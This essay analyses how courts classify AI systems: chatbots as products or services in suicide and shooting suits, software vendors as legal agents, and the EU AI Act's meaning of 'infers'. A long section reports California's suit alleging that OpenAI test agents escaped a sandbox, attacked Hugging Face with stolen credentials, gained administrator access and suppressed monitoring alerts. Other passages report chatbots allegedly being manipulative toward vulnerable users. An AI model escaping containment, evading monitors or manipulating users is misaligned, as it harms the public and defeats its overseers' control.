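If ChatGPT is a product, a person injured by a defect in it can win without proving that OpenAI was careless. This rule, strict product liability, applies to the makers and sellers of goods. A provider of services is normally liable only for negligence, and if the harm came from speech, the First Amendment may protect the company altogether. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often consult, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

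A federal court in Florida issued the first detailed ruling on a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that it imitated human mannerisms so well that users mistook the characters for real people.

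In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. The company had argued that its app was a service and that product liability does not cover ideas. Conway held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in its design, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The product claims could go ahead because, although the conversations themselves had harmed Setzer, the complaint alleged that they were possible only because of the design.

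Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app. That theory depends on distinguishing the model from the system. The app is the finished product, and the language model is a part that someone else may have supplied.

Courts distinguished physical products from the ideas in them before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. The court added in passing that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed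 to do.

ChatGPT resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart, and its design is harder to separate from its content than an ordinary app's. The developers of a ride-hailing app can add an age check or move a button without changing what users write to each other. Training a language model shapes its manner and content together, so engineers who want to make it less flattering have to change weights that also affect its other answers. Plaintiffs take advantage of this by criticizing the model's general tendencies, which are easier to plead as a design defect than any single sentence it writes. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes a press release in which the plaintiffs' lawyers call GPT-4o "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

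Other allegations are closer to the ideas side of Conway's line. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) opens with messages that GPT-4o allegedly sent to a man on the day he attempted suicide. OpenAI can reply that those messages are expression. The plaintiff would do better to identify a change that a careful developer would have made regardless of what the messages said, such as adding a rule that ends a conversation or brings in a human when a user is in danger.

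The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, partly over its alleged failure to intervene. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that nothing stopped the conversations. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. These defences are typical in product liability cases, but raising them doesn't concede that ChatGPT is a product, because defendants may plead alternative defences.

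*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the private suits in California now form a single coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. In October 2026 the Tech Justice Law Project expected four more to join. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a "product". The judge's view on that question will matter more than a ruling in any single suit, because it will shape all the coordinated cases.

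Two California judges differed on how to apply product liability law to social media platforms accused of addicting children. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the strict product liability claims but let negligence claims continue. A month later, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each disputed feature resembled a tangible product. A California judge will probably let at least the negligence claims against OpenAI proceed, because they don't depend on whether its software is a product. The outcome of strict liability claims is harder to predict, though the feature-by-feature approach fits claims about missing age checks and shut-offs well. A California Supreme Court decision or a statute classifying chatbots would replace both approaches.

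#### OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University suits

OpenAI has disputed that ChatGPT is a product in suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI first moved to dismiss her suit by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked the federal court to dismiss three of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarizes OpenAI's newer argument that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all, "much less a defective one".

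The first half of OpenAI's argument is stronger than the second. A chatbot's factual answer about how busy a building is at noon, for example, looks like the contents of the mushroom encyclopedia, and Conway's test would exclude a claim based on it. The second half goes further than *Garcia*, because it would also exclude claims about age checks, warnings and monitoring. *Garcia* does not bind the judge in the shooting cases, since one federal trial judge need not follow another, but the plaintiffs can cite it as the fullest treatment of the question under Florida law.

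The state of Florida also calls ChatGPT a product. In June 2026, it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, four counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, two allege negligence, two rely on product liability, and the other two allege fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Pleading several kinds of claim helps the state if a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service. The product liability counts would fail, but the state could still try to prove that OpenAI misled consumers, since companies can make false claims about services as well as goods.

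Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is that OpenAI gave false assurances of safety, including the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". They expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims at the same time. Each court applies its own state's law, so one court could classify ChatGPT as a product and another as a service.

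European courts will have less room to dispute whether AI software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product, and a recital includes AI systems. The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, which is close to the distinction Conway drew. The CJEU had made a similar distinction in *KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court held that bad advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. European judges will still have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a fault in the software or only incorrect information.

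#### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. It relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech, and Conway agreed that the company could assert that right on their behalf. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output is speech. The defendants had compared it with books, films and video games without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. (An LLM is a large language model.)

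The judge left open whether chatbot output is speech, and the company could have returned to the question with evidence. Its best evidence would probably have been about the people who trained the model and wrote the characters' instructions. If they deliberately chose what the characters would express, the output looks more like a video game's script. Evidence that nobody chose the sentences would help Garcia on this point, but would also let the company argue that nobody intended the harm.

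### Agent or tool

To software engineers, an agent is a kind of AI system, but in law it is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal may be liable for what the agent does. The two meanings are easy to confuse. The leading American case about AI and agency, *Mobley v. Workday*, involves an agent in the legal sense, and the alleged agent is a company.

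Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, and that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday answered that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. SCHUFA had similarly said that lenders decide about loans.

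Federal discrimination law applies to employers and defines them to include their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin wrote that the software was "participating in the decision-making process", not just applying the employers' criteria by rote, and contrasted it with ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and email. She dismissed his separate theory that Workday was an employment agency because the complaint did not allege that it found candidates for employers.

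Lin also worried that if the law treated decisions by software differently from decisions by people, as Workday's argument implied, employers could escape discrimination law by buying software to do their screening. The CJEU closed a similar gap in *SCHUFA*, and both courts relied on similar facts about how far customers follow the software's output. But the American ruling addresses only Mobley's allegations. Workday can still show that employers set the criteria and made the choices, which would make its software more like the spreadsheet.

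The ruling is compatible with *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the Ninth Circuit called a shopping assistant "a tool, not a person". Neither court held the software itself responsible. Lin held that a company could be an employer's agent because of the work its software did, but she did not treat the software as a legal person. In *Perplexity*, the judges asked who had entered Amazon's computers and found that the user had done so with the software's help.

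A Canadian tribunal considered a dispute over fare information from Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that the airline did not grant the discount after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's refund claim.

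In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is his, though many reports attributed it to Air Canada. He found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

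Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave him no information about it. He would presumably have reached the same result if an employee had typed the wrong rule into an ordinary web page. This makes the decision useful to customers, since a company cannot avoid liability for its chatbot's statements by explaining how complicated the chatbot is. The decision is much less useful for showing that a company is liable for everything an AI agent does elsewhere on the internet, because Air Canada had put this chatbot on its own site to answer this kind of question.

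A separate question is whether a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. According to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, a business owner argues that OpenAI should be bound by a contract that ChatGPT attempted to sign. She also alleges that confidentiality agreements she obtained from the chatbot left her intellectual property vulnerable.

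California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The business owner's difficulty is showing that ChatGPT had authority to act for OpenAI. Under agency law, a principal is bound if it authorised the agent or led the other side to believe it had. An agent cannot create that authority merely by claiming to have it. A customer who receives an offer from an airline's booking software has a good argument that the airline authorised it, but someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT to sign a document for OpenAI has a poor one, unless OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could do so.

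### Foreseeable or rogue: the Hugging Face attack

The most important dispute about a label began with an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, an environment it intended to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

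On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint also alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and that together they took some 17,600 hostile actions.

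The state alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards that it puts into its public models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that other agents attacked databases and foreign government systems, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta's lawyers reject the idea that the AI systems went wrong by themselves. They write that reporting and OpenAI's own statements have evoked "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok", whereas the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The label matters because "rogue" suggests an independent wrongdoer, whose crime may relieve others of blame. If the attack was foreseeable, the systems' owner is the obvious one to blame.

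#### The two legal theories

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Under the fraudulent branch, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while failing to comply with its own policies. A judge could decide this claim without a theory of machine behaviour, by comparing what OpenAI told people with what it did and asking whether the difference was misleading.

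The other theory is public nuisance, the law against activities that unreasonably interfere with the health, comfort or property of a large number of people. Lawyers once used it mainly against polluters and people who blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Bonta's assertion that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is therefore legally relevant. His lawyers say that any product relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk, which would easily satisfy the requirement that a nuisance affect many people.

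OpenAI can argue that such a danger is too general to be a nuisance. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2021 when it threw out an opioid judgment of several hundred million dollars against Johnson & Johnson, saying that nuisance law does not regulate the making and selling of lawful products. California's courts have been more willing to extend nuisance. Bonta's case is also closer to traditional nuisance than the opioid suits were, because it is about OpenAI's own testing, not what customers did with something it sold. It is still an open question whether exposing computers to attack interferes with the public in the way nuisance law requires.

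The state wants an injunction and the return of profits as well as monetary penalties. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of the "over 80" occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents counted as one violation, the total would be little more than $200,000 per defendant. But judges decide what counts as one violation. In California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, judges counted individual misleading communications, and the penalty after a 2022 appeal was about $302 million.

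#### Did California rely on SB 53?

The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, not SB 53. State officials had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In a loss-of-control case, that threshold requires death or bodily injury. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader original bill that the governor vetoed, told Pho that the governor should have signed the broader bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

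Besides its reporting rule, SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI did not implement the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, which could support a claim under SB 53. The state may have preferred older law because SB 53 offers a civil penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. If the state does so, OpenAI will probably argue that the legislature meant SB 53's own penalty to be the only remedy.

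#### "Loss of control" or "misalignment"?

The figure of over 80 incidents should be treated with some caution, because the state's lawyers paraphrase OpenAI's alleged admission rather than quote it. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta's press release gives a slightly different figure, "at least 80". In its public reply, OpenAI referred to "misaligned model activity" and "misalignment". Engineers use these terms for behaviour that departs from what developers or users want. An agent that ignores one instruction and stops when told to is misaligned, but few people would say that its developer had lost control of it.

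The dispute over the phrase "loss of control" could depend on what OpenAI's letters to the state say. If the letters used the phrase, OpenAI's lawyers will find it hard to argue that it does not fit. If they only listed incidents and the state supplied the label, OpenAI can contest whether it fits each one. The complaint is vague about which happened, as it is allowed to be, because a complaint does not have to prove anything. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted communications. Even the number of incidents is uncertain until OpenAI hands over more.

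OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. This is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement but a weak defence on foreseeability, because if every laboratory knew that agents behave like this, OpenAI knew it too.

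The fact that other laboratories took similar precautions does not help OpenAI much either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the forecast. Few tugs carried them, but the appeal court still held the owners responsible because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. That testimony could help OpenAI show that it followed common practice, but it could also help its opponents show that the practice is inadequate.

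OpenAI's lawyers will find a more useful weakness in the state's complaint, which says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and, in the next paragraph, calls the attack "the predictable result" of the company's culture. These statements can both be true. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a driver hit a telephone booth that the company had put close to a busy road, with a man trapped inside. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the accident foreseeable, because only the general kind of harm had to be foreseeable, not the way it happened. OpenAI may have been unable to predict which website its agents would attack, or how, but the state needs to show only that OpenAI had reason to expect capable hacking agents to attack someone if they got out.

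Foreseeability matters mainly in negligence cases, and California has not claimed negligence. But it will still matter for the nuisance claim, where OpenAI's knowledge of the danger is important, and for anyone who sues over losses from the attack. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Those documents help show a continuing danger, but because they came after July, they do not prove what OpenAI knew before then. The missed warnings in the weeks before July would be much better evidence of that.

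Other plaintiffs have chosen different labels. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a suit by nonprofits against OpenAI and four other AI companies, filed a few days before Bonta's. It uses OpenAI's own description of an agent as a system that can independently accomplish tasks for a user. It applies "loss of control" to events in which models acted "without human intervention", a phrase that, read literally, covers a lot of ordinary software. A judge may never have to consider how broad that phrase is, because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must first show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits may be able to do so, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to respond to a threat.

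Among the states that sued in October, Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix summarise the suits' wider concern as one about "rogue" agents. California's lawyers are right to avoid that word, because OpenAI could quote another state's description of its agents as rogue to argue that they acted outside anyone's control, although a judge in California would not have to defer to that description.

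### Why rulings on a motion to dismiss settle less than headlines suggest

On a motion to dismiss, or a demurrer in California, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim. The company has not yet presented its evidence. Newspapers often report a refusal to dismiss as a finding that a chatbot is a product or that its maker is liable, but the judge has usually decided less than that. In *Garcia*, nobody had shown at that stage that Character.AI's design was defective or that it caused Setzer's death.

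| Decision | Stage | Where the facts came from | What it left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | Motion to dismiss | Garcia's complaint | Whether the design was defective, and whether the output is speech |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) | Motion to dismiss | Mobley's complaint | Whether employers really delegated decisions to Workday, and whether the software discriminates |
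| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | Summary judgment | Undisputed evidence | How other readers would understand a false answer |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | Final decision on a small claim | Both sides' evidence | Liability for software outside the company's own website |

In *Walters*, decided two days before *Garcia*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge at first let the case proceed, but gave judgment for OpenAI once she had seen the evidence. The journalist had read warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, had received contradictory answers, and had soon established that the story was false. The judge concluded that a reader in his position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. OpenAI would have had a harder case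 if the reader had believed the story and repeated it.

A company that loses a motion to dismiss must normally wait until the end of the case to appeal, and many cases settle before then. In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas. Other judges don't have to follow the distinction, but they can adopt it if they find it persuasive.

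Procedural victories in the middle of a case can also mislead. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed *Mobley* to proceed as a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. She decided that the applicants had enough in common for the court to notify them and let them join, but she did not find that Workday had discriminated against any of them.

A successful motion to dismiss can settle more. If the judge in the Florida State University suits holds that ChatGPT is not a product under Florida law, the strict-liability claims will fail regardless of the evidence about its design, and the plaintiffs can appeal that ruling once the case ends. But the judge could also dismiss the suits because the gunman's crime broke the chain of causation, and leave the product question unanswered. The reasons for a dismissal therefore matter more than who won. A demurrer in *People v. OpenAI*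 could decide whether nuisance law covers dangerous computer testing, but not whether OpenAI actually lost control of its agents 80 times.

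## What will courts take "infers" to mean?

A credit-scoring program is an "AI system" under the AI Act only if it "infers" how to generate its outputs. The other parts of the definition in Article 3(1) exclude very little, because ordinary software also runs on machines, works without constant human help and produces outputs that affect people. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, agree with the legal scholar Philipp Hacker that inference is what separates AI systems from conventional software. But "infers" has at least three meanings, and they cover different sets of programs.

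### Three senses of the word

In ordinary English, to infer is to draw a conclusion from known or assumed facts. Statisticians use the word for estimating something about a population from a sample, such as the default rate among a country's borrowers from the records of 10,000 of them. Machine-learning engineers use it for running a trained model on new input. In credit scoring, the statistician's inference happens while a bank is building its model, and the engineer's happens every time somebody applies for a loan.

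Article 3(1) doesn't quite match either profession's usage. It requires a system to infer "how to generate outputs", rather than the outputs themselves. An engineer would say that a model infers a label from a picture, but wouldn't say that a trained model infers how to produce the label, because training has already fixed the method. The German text ("ableitet, wie") and the French ("déduit [...] la manière de") have the same construction, so the CJEU can't treat it as a quirk of the English version.

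In Recital 12, the capability to infer refers both to "the process of obtaining the outputs", which is close to the engineer's sense, and to a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which is closer to the statistician's. Obtaining outputs is not enough on its own, because the recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which would include a pocket calculator. For borderline software, the question is usually whether the model or algorithm was derived from data rather than written entirely by people.

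The available technical standard is too general to settle the matter. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises. According to a note in the standard, a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. A program that calculates income tax from a salary and a table of rates arguably meets that definition. The European Commission says only that its own reading does not contradict the standard.

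### What the Commission counts as inference

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase. They place "infers how to generate outputs" in the building phase and the process of obtaining outputs mainly in the use phase. A system does not have to show every element of the definition in both phases.

The guidelines take two kinds of technique from Recital 12. One is machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to achieve an objective. The Commission's examples include a spam filter trained on emails that people labelled, drug-discovery software that groups unlabelled chemical compounds, and a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error. The other kind is "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which need no training data. Experts write facts and rules, and the software draws conclusions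 from them, as early programs for medical diagnosis did.

The logic-based family is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of human-made rules, because doctors supplied every rule in those diagnostic programs. The best available distinction is that such a program combines rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, whereas a tax calculator follows fixed steps in a fixed order. The Commission does not apply this distinction consistently. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves with the minimax algorithm. It also refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic programs it includes.

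### Why large language models qualify on any reading

A large language model infers in all of these senses. Its developers derive the weights from a sample of text, which statisticians call inference, and the model performs what engineers call inference every time it replies. Nobody wrote the rules the model uses to pick its words, so the exclusion for rules defined solely by people cannot apply. The Commission cites language models that learn to predict the next token (a fragment of text) as an example of machine learning.

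A developer could argue that a model with fixed weights no longer infers how to do anything. One answer is the Commission's division into two phases, since the inferring took place during training. Another is Article 3(1), which provides only that a system "may" adapt after deployment.

Frontier developers would gain little even if they won this argument. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a separate definition that doesn't contain the word "infers". SB 53 uses the word, but it defines frontier models as heavily trained, and training is itself a way of deriving a model from data. The dispute matters for much simpler software, such as the programs banks, insurers and public authorities use to score people.

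### The trouble with paragraph 42

The Commission excludes four groups of systems:

- **Basic data processing**, such as a database query for last month's customers or a dashboard that charts sales.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as the chess program.
- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
- **Systems for improving mathematical optimisation**, such as a machine-learning model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating how clouds behave.

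Paragraph 42 of the guidelines, on optimisation, has caused the most confusion. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" well-established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". A regression is a formula that predicts a number or a probability from several factors, with weights calculated from past data. The Commission reasons that these models "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under Recital 12, however, the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing, so the two statements contradict each other if "infer" means the same thing in both.

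The Commission suggests a solution in the preceding paragraph, where it writes that some systems infer only "in a narrow manner" and may fall outside the definition because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. But Article 3(1) makes adapting after deployment optional, so a system can hardly fall outside the definition because it lacks that ability.

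Poretschkin and Naeven add a technical objection. Engineers fit every machine-learning model by mathematical optimisation, searching for the weights that minimise its errors. Regression is fitted the same way, and it does not generally accelerate or approximate an optimisation method.

Lawyers can therefore read paragraph 42 in two ways. A bank will say that the paragraph excludes regression models. Its opponent will say that the paragraph excludes only auxiliary software that makes some other calculation faster, and that a regression used to score people is not auxiliary to anything. The grammar favours the opponent, because "such as linear or logistic regression" describes the methods that the excluded systems speed up, not the excluded systems themselves. The examples also favour the opponent, because they concern weather, physics and satellite bandwidth, and none of them evaluates a person.

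The bank can also rely on a sentence suggesting that a system may be mere data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". Regression scorecards certainly meet that description. But a system's age is a poor test of whether it infers, and neither Article 3(1) nor Recital 12 mentions age.

### Five levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale. Each level adds another way for data to shape the rule that turns a system's inputs into its outputs.

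| Level | What comes from the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fixed mapping | Nothing; people specify the whole rule | Hand-written rules, averages and counts |
| 1. Parameters | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2. Selection | The choice among structures that people listed in advance | Regression with automated selection of factors |
| 3. Construction | The structure itself | Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods |
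| 4. Representation | The features in which the system describes its input | Deep neural networks, large language models |

They conclude that Level 0 is certainly not AI under the Act, that Levels 3 and 4 are, and that Levels 1 and 2 are unclear. Level 1 may fall outside the definition if paragraph 42 excludes regression, but it falls inside if deriving a model from data includes calculating its weights. The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it cannot classify the expert systems.

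The boundary between selecting and constructing is less firm than the table suggests, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose software may divide a scale from 0 to 100 at any whole number between them. With one cut there are 99 possible results, which a person could list in advance, so this is selection. With ten cuts there are more than 15 trillion, too many to usefully call a list. A judge would be reluctant to make a statute's scope depend on how many cuts, between one and ten, turn selection into construction.

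### One applicant, two scorecards

To test the scale, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both cards predict whether a borrower will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment, and both follow the same steps:

1. Divide each factor, such as monthly income, into ranges called bins.
2. Give each bin a "weight of evidence", the natural logarithm of its share of all good payers divided by its share of all defaulters. For people with two or more payments 30 to 59 days late, this is −1.895, which means that the bin's share of the defaulters is about 6.7 times its share of the good payers.
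3. Use logistic regression to calculate how heavily each factor should count. The formula is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x holds the applicant's values, w the weights and b a constant, and it turns the weighted sum into a probability.
4. Convert the result into points, so that every 20 points double the odds that the applicant will not default.

For the semi-automated card, a decision tree set the bin boundaries where they best separated defaulters from good payers, within limits the researchers had set. For instance, every bin had to contain at least 5% of the borrowers, and a higher income could never count against an applicant. Software then picked the factors one at a time, keeping each only if it improved the predictions enough. For the manual card, the researchers drew the boundaries themselves after studying tables of default rates and chose the factors by a fixed threshold, leaving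 only the regression weights to an algorithm.

| | Semi-automated card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|
| No payments 30–59 days late | 8 | 8 |
| One | −13 | −14 |
| Two or more | −28 | −29 |
| Monthly income of 2,000 | −5 | −3 |
| Monthly income of 4,000 | −3 | −2 |
| Monthly income of 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly income of 12,000 | 6 | 5 |

An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late once loses 16 points on either card. Their odds of repayment are about 43% lower than those of somebody who scores zero on both factors. The cards are also almost equally accurate. Given a randomly chosen defaulter and a randomly chosen good payer, the semi-automated card ranks them correctly 85.2% of the time and the manual card 85.0%.

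Their legal status may still differ. Poretschkin and Naeven assign a whole system the level of its highest-level component, so the manual card is at Level 1 and the semi-automated card is at Level 3 because of its decision tree. The table below adds two variants, one with hand-drawn bins but automated selection of factors, and one in which experts decide all the points.

| How the lender built the card | AI if the line is at Level 1? | At Level 2? | At Level 3? |
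|---|---|---|---|
| A decision tree draws the bins (Level 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts draw the bins, software selects the factors (Level 2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts do both, regression sets the weights (Level 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Experts decide all the points (Level 0) | No | No | No |

A court would need the lender's development records to see these differences, because the final model in each of the first three rows is a logistic regression. The records would also show what the experts changed. On the semi-automated card, two neighbouring income bins both carry −3 points, and an expert would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven regard that as a minor adjustment that leaves the card at Level 3. But they say that replacing the tree's boundaries with the experts' own "destroys the capability to infer".

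That last claim is too strong. The regression still calculates its weights from data, so the experts' involvement takes the card outside the Act only if Level 1 is not enough. The distinction would also be easy to abuse. Both methods produced identical bins for late payments, so a lender could run the decision tree, have an employee type in the same boundaries and call the card manual. Judges would probably treat that employee the way the Amsterdam court treated Uber's fraud reviewers, and ask for proof that the human contribution was more than symbolic.

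### Does regression count?

A lender's lawyer would first argue from the word "how" that people, rather than the software, decide how a logistic regression generates its output. An analyst decides in advance that the score will depend on a weighted sum of certain factors, and the data supply only the weights. Recital 12 also distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems", and statisticians were using regression before there were computers. Industry representatives repeatedly expressed similar doubts when the Commission consulted on the definition. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, regulators are uncertain too.

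The drafting history helps the lender somewhat. The Commission's 2021 proposal had an annex that listed AI techniques, including general statistical methods, and critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, replaced the annex with recitals, one of which named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final Act does not mention logistic regression. The CJEU relied on drafting documents in *Tom Kabinet*, so a lender could argue that the legislature considered regression and took it out. But the original annex also listed machine learning, and nobody thinks that deleting the annex excluded machine learning. The legislature may have wanted a definition that would not go out of date.

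The lender's best point may be that a broad reading has no obvious limit. Mathematically, an average is the simplest regression, because it is the number that minimises the squared errors when the formula contains no factors. The Commission excludes forecasts based on averages, and hardly anyone would call them AI. The lender can ask why calculating a dozen numbers from past data should count as inference if calculating one does not.

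The case for a broad reading rests on the word "solely" in Recital 12. The recital excludes rules that people alone have defined, and a regression scorecard doesn't qualify because no person decided that one late payment should lower the score by 14 points. The recital's positive wording also supports this reading, since the lender derived a model from data and the recital treats "modelling", along with learning and reasoning, as going beyond basic data processing. The argument for a broad reading is stronger than the lender's argument about "how", because the weights are a large part of how the card produces its score.

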